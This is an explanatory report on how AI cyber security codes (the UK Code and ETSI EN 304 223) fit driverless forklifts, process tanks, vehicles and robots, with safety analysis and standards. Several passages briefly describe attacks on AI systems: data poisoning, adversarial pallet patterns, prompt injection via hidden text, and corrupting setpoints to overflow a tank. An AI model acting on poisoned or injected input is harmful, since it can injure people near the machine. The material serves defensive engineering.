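# Applying AI cybersecurity guidance to robots, vehicles and industrial plant

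## AI security codes and the machines they are applied to

An AI security code sets baseline requirements for protecting AI systems against people who would tamper with them, trick them or steal from them. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) then turned it into a European Standard with nearly the same text, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Both apply to AI systems in general, including customer-service chatbots and learned models that steer trucks, and exclude only systems that academics build purely for research.

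The truck is a cyber-physical system, meaning one in which computers read sensors and control equipment that changes the physical world, for example by moving, heating or pumping something. In factories, power stations and waterworks, the hardware and software that monitor and control such equipment are called operational technology (OT), as distinct from the information technology (IT) used in offices.

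### From sensor to actuator

A home heating system runs a basic control loop. A sensor measures the room temperature. A computer, called the controller, compares the reading with a target, called the setpoint, and works out a command. An actuator, a device that turns commands into physical action, opens the valve or fires the burner. The room warms, the sensor takes another reading, and the loop starts again. A driverless vehicle runs the same loop many times a second, with cameras as sensors and a steering motor and brakes as actuators.

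A machine can carry out a command without anyone reviewing it. A person can ignore a bad answer from a chatbot, but a valve opens when the command arrives. Errors also affect later decisions, because a false reading produces a wrong action, and that action changes the surroundings on which the next decision is based.

Safety engineers talk about hazards, while security specialists talk about threats. A hazard is a state of the machine that can lead to injury or damage, whatever caused it. An overheated deep fryer is a hazard whether the thermostat broke or someone jammed it. A threat is a way someone could deliberately make the system misbehave, such as recording the radio signal of a garage-door remote and replaying it while a child stands under the door. Many hazards arise without an attacker, and some threats, such as the theft of training data, may create no hazard.

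Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems acting correctly and on time. The sensor that reopens a lift door when an arm is in the gap is an example. A handrail is not, because it protects people without having to act. A safety function is a specific action that prevents or ends a hazard, such as cutting a microwave oven's power when its door opens. The safe state is the condition a machine should enter when something goes wrong. For the oven, that means switching off, but stopping immediately is not safest for every machine. A car that loses power on a motorway, for example, is safer rolling to the hard shoulder than stopping in the middle lane.

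Security usually means keeping information and systems confidential, intact and available. It overlaps with safety but does not guarantee it, since a vehicle that nobody has hacked can still run someone over.

### How much authority the AI has

The damage an attacker can do by corrupting an AI system depends heavily on what the system is allowed to do. A system with the least authority advises a person, who decides. One with more authority changes a setpoint, which an ordinary controller then works to reach. One with the most authority commands an actuator directly.

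Industrial engineers use the Purdue Model to sort a plant's equipment and networks into levels, from field devices at the bottom to business systems at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published in December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other security agencies, from seven countries in all, sorts industrial uses of AI by these levels. The table sets its examples beside the three degrees of authority.

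| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses listed by CISA | Degree of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations | None, but every command ends here |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process or line | Lightweight trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing loads and holding a known safe state | Can command actuators |
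| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operator screens for one process | Early warning of equipment faults | Advice; setpoint changes can also enter here |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and data archives | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators | Advice; a site-wide optimiser could also send setpoints down |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company IT | Workflow improvement, joint analysis of OT and IT data | Mostly advice |

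CISA itself makes a coarser distinction between passive systems, whose recommendations can go through a plant's existing procedure for approving changes, and active systems, which influence control directly. It urges caution with active systems because a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and it advises plants to limit active control without a human in the loop. CISA also says that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

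None of the uses listed for levels 2 and 3 has an AI system writing a setpoint. The omission is awkward because the risk of this middle degree of control is easy to underrate. If the permitted range is wide, a bad setpoint can do as much harm as a bad command to the valve, even though the AI system only enters a number, much as an operator would, and the controller below it is conventional and well understood. The line between recommending and deciding is also blurred, because an operator who accepts every recommendation without checking has in practice handed over the decision. CISA warns that reliance on AI can erode the manual skills an operator would need to disagree.

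Two invented machines, one for each of the higher degrees, will serve as examples.

The first is a forklift in a warehouse. Cameras and a laser scanner feed a learned model, which recognises pallets, racks and people and directly sets the steering, speed and fork height. A server elsewhere in the building sends the forklift jobs. People on foot use the same aisles. The obvious hazard is the forklift moving towards a person, and the obvious safe state is a standstill, although braking hard with a heavy load raised can tip the forklift over. In the Purdue model, the forklift combines levels 0 to 2 in one chassis, and the job server is at level 3.

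The second is a tank in a chemical plant. A conventional controller holds the flow of liquid into the tank at a setpoint by moving a valve. Every few minutes, an AI system reads the level, the temperature and the demand from the next stage of the process, and writes a new setpoint, but it does not control the valve directly. If the setpoint is too high for too long, the tank overflows. Closing the inlet is the natural safe state, provided that the equipment upstream can handle a sudden stop.

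### How the codes came about

The UK Code developed from guidelines that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in November 2023 with the endorsement of 19 international partners. From 15 May to 9 August 2024, DSIT sought views on a draft code of 12 principles and a plan to submit it to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) records 123 responses, about two thirds of them from organisations. Of the 116 respondents who answered the question on the overall plan, 80% agreed with it. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

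The most common request was for more detail on how to put the principles into practice. DSIT commissioned an implementation guide to provide this detail and kept the Code itself short so that it would not be prescriptive. It also added a thirteenth principle, on the end of a system's life, and published both documents on 31 January 2025.

ETSI issued its version in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. Making it a European Standard mainly changed its status. ETSI held a formal approval procedure from 8 September to 8 December 2025, involving the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries, and adopted EN 304 223 on the day the procedure closed. The national bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards.

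DSIT had promised to update the UK Code to mirror the ETSI standard, but the update had apparently not happened by the autumn of 2026. In January 2026 the British technology trade association techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) that the update would come soon. In May the government's web page for the Code, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), still listed only the original publication in its history. The responsible team moved to a new Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport in July, and the contents list of its September bulletin, the *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026), has no item on the Code.

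This matters little in practice because the provisions of the two documents match almost word for word. The standard renumbers them, extends the definition of one role to cover ongoing maintenance and adds pointers to the EU's AI Act. An organisation that has worked through the UK text has hardly anything to redo.

### Thirteen principles, "shall" and "should"

Both documents divide an AI system's life cycle into five phases and assign each principle to one phase. The requirements are in numbered provisions under each principle. The table gives one shortened provision from the ETSI text for each principle.

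| Phase | Principle | One of its provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of AI security threats and risks | Staff training shall include AI security |
| | 2. Design for security as well as functionality and performance | Systems shall withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failure of the AI |
| | 3. Evaluate the threats and manage the risks | Developers and operators shall analyse threats to their systems |
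| | 4. Enable human responsibility | Designers should build in the means for human oversight |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect the assets | Organisations shall keep an inventory of assets and their connections |
| | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers and operators shall write, test and maintain incident and recovery plans |
| | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers and operators shall re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use |
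| | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers shall keep an audit trail of the system's design |
| | 9. Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation | Operators shall test the system before deployment |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | Operators shall explain the system's limitations and potential failure modes |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain security updates, patches and mitigations | Developers shall provide security updates where possible |
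| | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Operators shall log system and user actions |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Whoever retires a system shall securely delete the applicable data and configuration details |

"Shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Under Principle 9, an operator shall test the system before deployment and should use independent security testers. A warehouse that tested its forklift with its own staff would meet the requirement but not follow the recommendation.

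The code is voluntary, but DSIT expects anyone who seeks to adhere to it to meet at least all the "shall" provisions. Some respondents to the call for views wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory at once, but the government declined. A customer can still make the code binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract.

Being a European Standard does not make the text law either. Some European standards are "harmonised", which means that a product built to them is legally presumed to conform to the relevant EU legislation once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard. *ETSI Activities in Artificial Intelligence and Data* distinguishes these from the documents ETSI writes for worldwide use, and gives EN 304 223 as an example of the latter. The Estonian standards body, which had the standard in force by 31 December 2025, lists "None" under directives and regulations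 in its catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the standard as supporting the cyber security provisions of the AI Act, which may well help a manufacturer but is much weaker than a presumption of conformity.

### The engineers' objection

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional society with more than 155,000 members, responded to the 2024 *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI*. It called the draft code a sensible mechanism but "most applicable to applications that are purely software based", and said the proposals did not seem to fully consider systems that direct physical equipment. The risk assessment DSIT had commissioned contained no cyber-physical examples such as autonomous vehicles, though an attack on one could create a serious hazard. The proposals also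 did not separate critical applications from consumer apps.

The IET asked in particular for guidance on how roles are allocated and on machines that adapt during use. The draft gave duties to developers, system operators and data controllers, but the IET could not tell who would count as the end-user of a driverless farm or industrial vehicle. A machine that adapts by learning from its surroundings might learn the wrong thing while the people around it still believed it was working properly.

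The government's reply does not address the point about physical machines. DSIT put safety outside the scope of the Code, along with ethics and bias, and in one provision it replaced the word "safety" with "security". To show that others in government were looking after AI safety, it named the Online Safety Act, which deals with harmful content, and the AI Safety Institute, which tests the most powerful models. Neither has much to do with machines such as forklifts, and the reply does not mention the machinery safety rules that are relevant to them.

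Later documents support the IET's view. The use cases ETSI highlights from its implementation guide are a company chatbot, a hospital chatbot, a model that generates text, sound and images, a fraud detector and a legal research tool. In December 2025, CISA and its partners wrote that current international AI standards broadly suit IT environments, and that the lack of OT-oriented standards is a difficulty for plant owners. They still suggest that owners evaluate a list of leading standards, including TS 104 223, for their own plant. One of the partners was the NCSC, which had worked with DSIT on the UK Code.

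The objection is narrow, because the IET asked for an explanation of how the principles apply to physical systems, not for different principles. Much of the text applies unchanged, since the forklift's owner needs an inventory, logs and a recovery plan as much as a bank does. The difficult provisions are those whose meaning changes when the system's output is a movement or a flow of liquid.

Guidance on those provisions is not expected soon. When ETSI (2026) announced the standard in January, it promised only one domain-specific companion, a report on generative AI covering deepfakes, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, is studying a more relevant document, *Security framework for physical AI systems*. This proposed recommendation covers AI connected to sensors and actuators, and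 its target date is the last quarter of 2028.

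## Checking each principle of the code against a physical machine

The IET was responding to a draft, so anyone relying on its objection today has to check it against the text ETSI adopted and the guide to applying that text. The objection is partly right. Four of the 13 principles apply to the forklift as written, six need something added, and three can reduce safety if an operator follows them exactly.

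### Four scenarios, all digital

John Sotiropoulos, a senior security architect at the IT company Kainos, wrote the original *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* for DSIT, and officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each draft. The guide illustrates the code's provisions with four scenarios. In the first, an organisation builds a chatbot on another company's language model. In the second, a software company trains a model to detect fraudulent payments. In the third, a technology company sells access to a model for text, audio and images. In the fourth, a small organisation develops an open-access language model for legal work and other uses. The closest example to a physical application is a variant of the fourth, in which a rural development organisation gives farmers advice on crops and pests, but the farmer still decides whether to spray.

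ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems*, the European version, came out in May 2025. It has the same four scenarios but adds definitions of harm, hazard and hazardous situation. According to a note on external components, under product safety regulation, risks to AI security include risks that can lead to hazardous situations. The references for risk assessment include the EU's Machinery Directive, and those for choosing controls include a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk profile for traffic sign recognition in autonomous vehicles. The worked examples next to these additions are still about chatbots, payments and language models, so they don't show a manufacturer how to apply the guidance to a machine such as a forklift.

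The standard's examples of attacks have a similar slant. Under provision 5.1.3-1, developers and operators shall analyse threats to their systems, and their analysis should address AI-specific attacks "such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference". Data poisoning means planting bad examples in the training data, which could teach the forklift to overlook people in orange vests. The other two are attacks on privacy and would not change how the forklift drives. Model inversion works out sensitive training data from a model's outputs, and membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data.

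The list is open-ended, and another provision covers adversarial attacks, in which someone crafts an input to make a model go wrong. The text therefore covers forged pallet labels, but an analyst who starts from the three examples will work on the wrong problems first.

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies wrote that international AI standards are broadly aligned to IT environments. They named two further difficulties for plant owners. Auditors may struggle to trace an AI system's decisions, and AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. The agencies were commenting on the standards' fit rather than their quality, since the same document refers readers to the UK Code and its guide for scenario-based advice. Their remark on standards supports the IET's view, but it is a single sentence with no analysis and doesn't identify which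 provisions cause problems.

### All 13 principles, applied to the forklift

The table checks the forklift against the principles in ETSI's standard. Most principles contain several provisions, and the verdict reflects the provision that fits worst. "Needs an addition" means an operator could meet every provision and still leave a hazard unaddressed. "Can conflict" means a literal reading could lead to a decision a safety engineer would reject.

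| Principle | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise awareness | Carries over | Role-specific training suits technicians and shift supervisors as well as IT staff |
| 2. Design for security | Needs an addition | Designers must also settle what the truck does when the model fails, and how fast it may go |
| 3. Evaluate threats, manage risks | Can conflict | Corporate risk tolerance may rule out a control that protects people on foot |
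| 4. Enable human responsibility | Needs an addition | No supervisor can review steering commands that arrive many times a second |
| 5. Protect the assets | Needs an addition | Restoring the software does not lift a fallen pallet off anyone |
| 6. Secure the infrastructure | Can conflict | Access controls that keep intruders out can also keep a bystander from stopping the truck |
| 7. Secure the supply chain | Needs an addition | The provisions centre on software and models, but brakes and scanners have suppliers too |
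| 8. Document data, models and prompts | Carries over | Records of limitations and failure modes also help whoever investigates a collision |
| 9. Test and evaluate | Needs an addition | A security test does not measure stopping distance with a full load |
| 10. Communicate with users | Needs an addition | The required guidance goes to users, but people on foot in the aisles need some as well |
| 11. Maintain updates | Can conflict | A security patch can change how the truck brakes or recognises people |
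| 12. Monitor behaviour | Carries over | Logs of system and user actions serve an accident inquiry as well as a security one |
| 13. Dispose of data and models | Carries over | The owner wipes maps, models and passwords before selling the truck |

Two of the three conflicts come from ordinary good practice in IT. Under principle 6, ETSI's guide recommends giving people access according to their roles, and elsewhere it recommends multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. These controls suit the server that sends the forklift its jobs, but they would be dangerous on the truck's emergency stop, because a passer-by who sees someone pinned against a rack has no account to log in with. A sensible design restricts access to whatever starts the truck or widens what it may do, and leaves the stop button open to everyone. A prankster can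 then halt the truck, but the warehouse has to accept that nuisance.

On principle 11, the IET told DSIT that security updates are a "dual risk" because an update can carry malicious code. It asked for updates to go through testing and certification. For a machine, even a genuine update is a risk if nobody has checked how it affects the machine's movement. The IET also wanted principle 7 to include suppliers of hardware platforms. The adopted text still requires secure "software supply chain processes", although it extends some duties to components in general.

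Most of these conclusions also hold for the chemical tank. Principle 4 fits the tank better, because setpoints change only every few minutes, which gives an operator time to review each one. Principle 6 raises a different problem. If a security team responds to an intrusion by cutting the AI system's network connection, the conventional controller will keep delivering the flow specified by the last setpoint.

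### Withstanding failure: provision 5.1.2-2

The code requires developers and operators to design and implement AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". DSIT added this provision after the call for views, using wording that a few respondents had proposed. It is valuable for machines because it requires designers to plan for the AI breaking down as well as for attacks. It does not specify what the machine should do while the AI is failing or under attack.

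That omission rarely matters for software. ETSI's guidance on the provision recommends modelling the threats, attaching a test to each standard control, and designing in monitoring and recovery. Its suggested recovery for a chatbot is that the owner switch off automated replies until the system is sound again. Switching off a chatbot annoys customers, but a forklift whose controller is switched off while it is moving still has momentum, and it may be holding a tonne of goods three metres up.

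Suppose the truck is travelling at 2 metres per second when its camera feed freezes, and the control software takes half a second to detect the fault. The truck covers 1 metre before the brakes engage. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared takes another 2 metres, and the truck needs 3 metres of clear aisle. Braking twice as hard reduces the total to 2 metres but may tip the truck over if the load is high. The designer could claim that either design withstands the failure. Which one is safe depends on the height of the load and on who is standing in the aisle, and the designer has to work that out beforehand.

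The tank's failure is harder to notice. If the AI system crashes, the conventional controller holds the last setpoint and its own loop looks normal. If inflow exceeds outflow by 10 litres a minute and the tank has 600 litres of free space, it overflows after an hour. One remedy is a setpoint that expires unless the AI system renews it. When it expires, the controller falls back to a flow that the outlet can always carry away.

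To make the provision work for a machine, the design documents should therefore record four things about each failure: how the machine detects it and how quickly, which state the machine moves to, what moves it there if the AI isn't working, and who may restart it. CISA advises owners to add the new failure states, including ways to bypass or replace the AI system, to their existing functional safety and incident procedures, and to set thresholds for reverting to non-AI control.

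CISA also wants AI systems to fail without disrupting critical operations. This suits a waterworks better than a warehouse, where interrupting the forklift's work is often the safe outcome. ETSI's guide suggests that a language-model provider use backup infrastructure to keep its service running through an attack. A forklift fleet run on that principle might keep driving while an attacker steered it.

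### Permissions without limits: provision 5.1.2-6

The code requires developers and operators to give an AI system that interacts with other systems only the permissions it needs to function, and to assess the risks of granting them. Security specialists call this restriction least privilege. For example, a payroll program might be allowed to read staff records but not delete them.

ETSI's guidance on this provision comes close to a hazard analysis, although its chatbot example concerns harm to the organisation rather than to people nearby. The guidance warns that an AI system's actions are not fully predictable and that an attacker can coerce them. It recommends assessing every state the model could get into, including unintended ones. For the chatbot, it suggests checking what would happen if the system used its connections in the wrong order, and asking a security specialist what harm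 it could do to the organisation with its permissions.

The provision's remedy falls short because a permission usually either allows an action or forbids it. The forklift needs to steer, drive and lift to do its job, so its permissions are already minimal. They are the same at any speed, but the harm it can do increases with speed. The energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed, so a forklift and load weighing 4,000 kilograms carry 18,000 joules at 3 metres per second and only 4,500 joules at half that speed.

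The tank's AI system has a single permission, to write the inflow setpoint. Even if normal production needs only 20 to 40 litres a minute, that permission also allows a setpoint of 90.

A strict assessor could argue that nobody needs a setpoint of 90, so the permission should stop at 40. That reading is sensible, and a buyer would do well to write it into the contract, but a setting that is "required for functionality" may still be unsafe. The speed a warehouse needs to meet its delivery targets, for example, may be too fast near a person. Safe limits also change with the situation. A truck can safely raise its forks fully at a standstill or turn briskly with them down, but turning briskly with the forks fully raised can overturn it.

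The ETSI standard calls limits of this kind guardrails, which it defines as predefined constraints that control an AI system's outputs and behaviour, with safety as one of their purposes. The term appears in only one provision, 5.2.4-1.1, which recommends that developers list their guardrails in the documentation. No provision requires a developer to have any. CISA comes closer by advising owners to establish safe operating bounds for OT devices, mainly to detect drift, model changes and security problems. An owner who applies provision 5.1.2-6 to a machine should add these bounds to the list of permissions, with the speed, force, energy or flow for each one.

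### Whose risk tolerance: provision 5.1.3-1.3

After analysing their risks, operators shall choose controls based on a range of considerations, including "the cost of implementation in line with their ...". Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation will accept.

Most companies manage security this way, and it makes sense when the company that accepts the risk also suffers the loss. ETSI's guide recommends scoring each threat by impact and likelihood. In its fraud detection example, poisoning and evasion attacks (inputs altered to fool the model) rate High because fraudulent transactions are costly. Prompt injection, in which hidden text gives a chatbot new instructions, rates High if the chatbot helps with recruitment and Low if it summarises internal documents. The recruitment example suggests the method can take outsiders into account, but the guide does not explain how much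 weight to give them.

A company's risk calculation can go wrong by counting injury to a person only as a possible claim for damages. Suppose a second laser scanner would cost the warehouse £2,000 per truck per year. It would prevent a collision that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost the company £500,000. The expected loss is £500 a year, which is less than the cost of the scanner, so a company with an ordinary tolerance for risk would leave it out.

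Safety law starts with the duty to protect that person. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees, and other people their work affects, so far as is reasonably practicable. An employer can omit a precaution because of its cost only if that cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, regardless of how much risk the board is comfortable with.

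The provision allows an operator to put legal requirements first. Its list of considerations is open-ended, ETSI's guide says the scoring should account for regulatory risk, and the standard acknowledges that organisations may have further responsibilities under other regimes. The danger is that an operator will score every risk on a single scale, so that preventing an injury to a passer-by competes with preventing a data leak for the same budget. ETSI's definitions don't address this problem, because they describe risk assessment as dealing with threats to "the security or functionality of an AI system", which does not cover injuries to people nearby.

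Operators can avoid the conflict by sorting the threats before they score them. Any threat that could injure someone goes to the safety assessment, where the legal test applies. Operators then use corporate risk tolerance to decide what to do about the rest.

### Restoring a known good state: provision 5.2.1-3.1

Operators should be able to restore a known good state, usually a trusted saved version of the system. The draft code required this, but DSIT reduced it to a recommendation in response to feedback. The code still requires operators to have disaster recovery plans that cover attacks on AI.

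ETSI's guide advises regular backups of models, data and configurations, but notes that restoring them is not always possible and that the owner may have to train a new model. Restoring a clean model resolves most of an incident involving a fraud detector, but for the forklift it fixes only the software. Someone still has to repair the bent rack, clear the fallen load and clean up whatever spilled from the tank into the drain.

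Restoring the software can even create a new hazard, because a backup may include the equipment's state at the time it was made. If it records the forks as lowered when they are now raised, or the tank as 60% full when it is now at 95%, the system acts on false information until it reads its sensors again. If a collision has knocked the scanner out of alignment, the new readings will be wrong too.

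In one example, the guide suggests restoring backups automatically to speed up recovery. Automation is reasonable for copying files but a bad idea for restarting the truck, because someone may be in front of it clearing up the load.

The saved version can also have the same weakness as the one it replaces. If an attacker tampered with the model, an older copy is clean. But if the attacker stuck a printed pattern on a pallet and the model misread it, the older copy will probably misread it as well.

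A recovery plan for a machine therefore begins with putting it in a safe state, then helping anyone hurt and containing any spill. Staff then inspect the equipment and check its sensors before they restore the software and restart the machine under supervision. CISA treats a known good state and thresholds for safe behaviour as ways for staff to tell when they need to restore from a backup.

### Baseline, modules or framework

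Defenders of the code can fairly answer much of this. ETSI describes the standard's contents as baseline security requirements, which makes them a minimum. Sotiropoulos notes that organisations that follow the code must still meet their other regulatory obligations. DSIT also designed its cyber security codes as modules to be used together. They range from basic advice for every organisation to advice for particular products or domains, and each organisation picks the codes and provisions that fit its business and technology.

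Three of the four provisions above do not cover the physical side, but other rules can cover it without contradicting the code. A security code need not specify braking distances, for example, so these omissions are not a good reason to call it incomplete.

The answer is weaker in two respects. First, the modules DSIT lists are all about security. They cover cyber governance, software vendors, connected devices for consumers and businesses, and app stores. A forklift owner could adopt several of them and still have no guidance on stopping distance. The missing modules have to come from machinery law and sector standards. DSIT did not write these and does not describe how they fit with the Code.

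The other weakness is that modules can conflict. Neither the Code nor the standard has a rule for which requirement prevails when risk tolerance conflicts with a safety duty, or when access control gets in the way of an emergency stop. Even within cyber security, some respondents told DSIT that the modular approach and the number of codes were confusing, and others could not see how the Code fitted with other government publications. DSIT classed both as less common themes, meaning that fewer than 15% of those who answered the question raised them. It said it would consider how best to explain the approach.

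The IET wanted the government to offer a framework, modelled on NIST's Cyber Security Framework, instead of a code. It argued that the proposals generalised too much about AI, and that a framework would let the government align all the relevant standards, not just one. It also urged that existing standards apply wherever possible and that the new text cover only the gaps AI creates.

Both approaches rely on several documents working together. With modules, each organisation combines the documents for itself, while under the IET's proposal the government would combine them once for everybody. A warehouse company with no safety engineer or security team would be much better off with the IET's proposal.

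The drawback of a framework is that an arrangement of other organisations' standards is harder to write into a contract, or to audit, than a "shall" provision. The IET seems to have recognised this difficulty. It pointed out that standards such as IEC 62443, on the security of industrial control systems, had taken a long time to develop, and asked whether the government should set interim requirements.

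An operator does better to keep the code's requirements and link them to safety rules in the compliance checklist, which needs only two extra columns. The first names the safety rule that governs the physical consequence of each provision, and the second records which document prevails if they conflict. The second is usually easy to fill in, because a voluntary code cannot override a legal duty. To fill in the first, the operator has to find out which safety rules apply to the machine.

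## Finding the safety and security rules that already apply

An operator can find the safety and security rules that already apply to a machine by asking what type of machine it is, where it will be sold and used, how much authority its AI has, and whether the AI performs a safety function. The first two answers determine which laws apply. The other two determine how much work those laws and their supporting technical standards will involve.

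### Four questions about the machine

The rules that apply to a machine depend on its legal category. A forklift and a delivery van both have wheels, brakes and steering, but EU law treats the van as a road vehicle and the forklift as machinery. The van needs type approval, so an authority must approve the design before anyone can sell the van. The forklift's manufacturer can usually assess its own product and attach the CE mark. A forklift designer may borrow ideas from vehicle security standards, but the standard that fits is ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks.

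The laws that apply to a machine can depend on where it is sold. Great Britain has its own Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008, but a British forklift sold in Cyprus must meet EU rules. According to Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*, the Cypriot labour inspectorate will apply the EU's new machinery rules in full to both new and used machines from Britain.

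What the AI is allowed to control rarely changes which law applies, but it changes how much an assessor should ask for. If the AI only forecasts maintenance, the AI security code and the plant's existing procedures cover most of the risk. If it can write a setpoint, a process safety engineer has to review what the worst permitted setpoint would do. If it commands actuators, the safety assessment of the whole machine should cover its behaviour.

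A related term in the EU's AI Act, "safety component", complicates the question about safety functions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition in July 2026. The term now covers a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and also any component whose failure endangers people or property. An explanatory recital adds that AI intended solely for automation, convenience or better performance does not fulfil a safety function.

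The forklift's driving model is meant to automate driving, so on that reading it has no safety function. But its failure can injure someone, which appears to make it a safety component. A manufacturer who read only the recital could easily conclude that it isn't one. The AI Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if an outside body must also assess the product.

### Three places for the AI

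Engineers can use ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), to answer the fourth question. The technical report covers three cases, all of which could occur on the forklift.

In one case, the AI is part of the safety function. A learned model recognises a person and applies the brakes, and nothing else on the truck would do so. In another, the AI drives, but a conventional safeguard, a laser scanner with fixed programming, stops the truck when anything enters a set area in front of it. In the third, engineers use AI to design the protection, for example to write the scanner's software, but the AI itself is never installed on the truck.

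The report subdivides these cases into usage levels. The examples in the table apply them to the forklift and the tank.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | A model detects people and brakes the truck |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A model checks the scanner for dirt and alerts a technician |
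| B1 | Development tool for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the code that shuts the tank's inlet |
| B2 | Development tool for a function that cannot | An AI tool designs the display that warns of a high level |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The driving model's mistakes make the scanner stop the truck more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model forecasts maintenance from a copy of the tank's data |

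Level C deserves more attention than its low position in the list suggests. Suppose a conventional switch closes the tank's inlet when the tank gets too full, and fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the engineers expected it to be needed once in ten years, they could expect one overflow in 1,000 years. An attacker could leave the switch alone and corrupt the AI system so that the tank gets too full every month, which would raise the expected rate to one overflow in about eight years.

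TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Class II technology requires additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III technology, engineers cannot identify additional methods that would be sufficient. A simple model with a known physical basis might be Class I, while the forklift's vision model would be Class II at best.

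This scheme exists because established functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and ISO/IEC notes that some explicitly forbid it. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, lists AI-based fault correction as "not recommended" at the top three of its four reliability levels. A designer who puts a learned model inside a safety function therefore has to build much of the justification from scratch. Putting conventional protection around the AI is easier, because existing standards cover that protection.

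TR 5469 contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a machine to it. Its intended successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have them. According to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, the committee deleted its original single-document project in May 2024. The work now has three parts: requirements, guidance and examples.

According to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance, a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series, which will cover in general terms how security threats can affect safety. None of the three parts appears to be out yet. The German standards body DIN still describes the requirements as a project in its entry, *Artificial intelligence*. The comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence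 — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Until the series appears, a buyer can ask a supplier for the machine's TR 5469 usage level and the reasons for it, which is useful even if it doesn't lead to a certificate.

### A road vehicle

UN Regulation 155 covers the cyber security of a self-driving delivery van on public roads in the EU, and UN Regulation 156 covers its software updates. The EU has made compliance with both a condition of type approval for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. Under Regulation 155, an authority first certifies the manufacturer's system for managing cyber security, for up to three years at a time, and then approves each type of vehicle. Regulation 156 follows the same pattern for updates. The United States does not take part in this system, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

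ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, describes how to do cybersecurity engineering throughout a vehicle's life. It is voluntary, but manufacturers commonly use it to show that they meet Regulation 155.

None of these three documents deals specifically with learned models. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, fills part of that gap by covering the safety of AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which deals with faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera blinded by low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 is also voluntary, and is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

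The AI Act adds little for now because its requirements for high-risk AI do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. The EU intends to write equivalent requirements into vehicle law later. The van's manufacturer must therefore comply with Regulations 155 and 156 to sell the vehicle. It can also use ISO/SAE 21434 to organise the security work and ISO/PAS 8800 to argue that the driving model is safe, but neither standard is compulsory.

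### An industrial robot

An industrial robot arm that uses a learned model to pick parts out of a bin is machinery, like the forklift. Its main safety standard is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the fence, the gripper and the space where people work. The new edition adds cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. The standard is voluntary. A buyer should check whether the EU's Official Journal lists the 2025 edition, because the presumption of conformity depends on that listing.

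The law behind the standard will change on 20 January 2027, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that manufacturers must use the Directive up to 19 January and the Regulation from the next day. Some notices, including the Cypriot one, still give 14 January. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that this date comes from the text as first published, and that a correction changed it a few days after publication.

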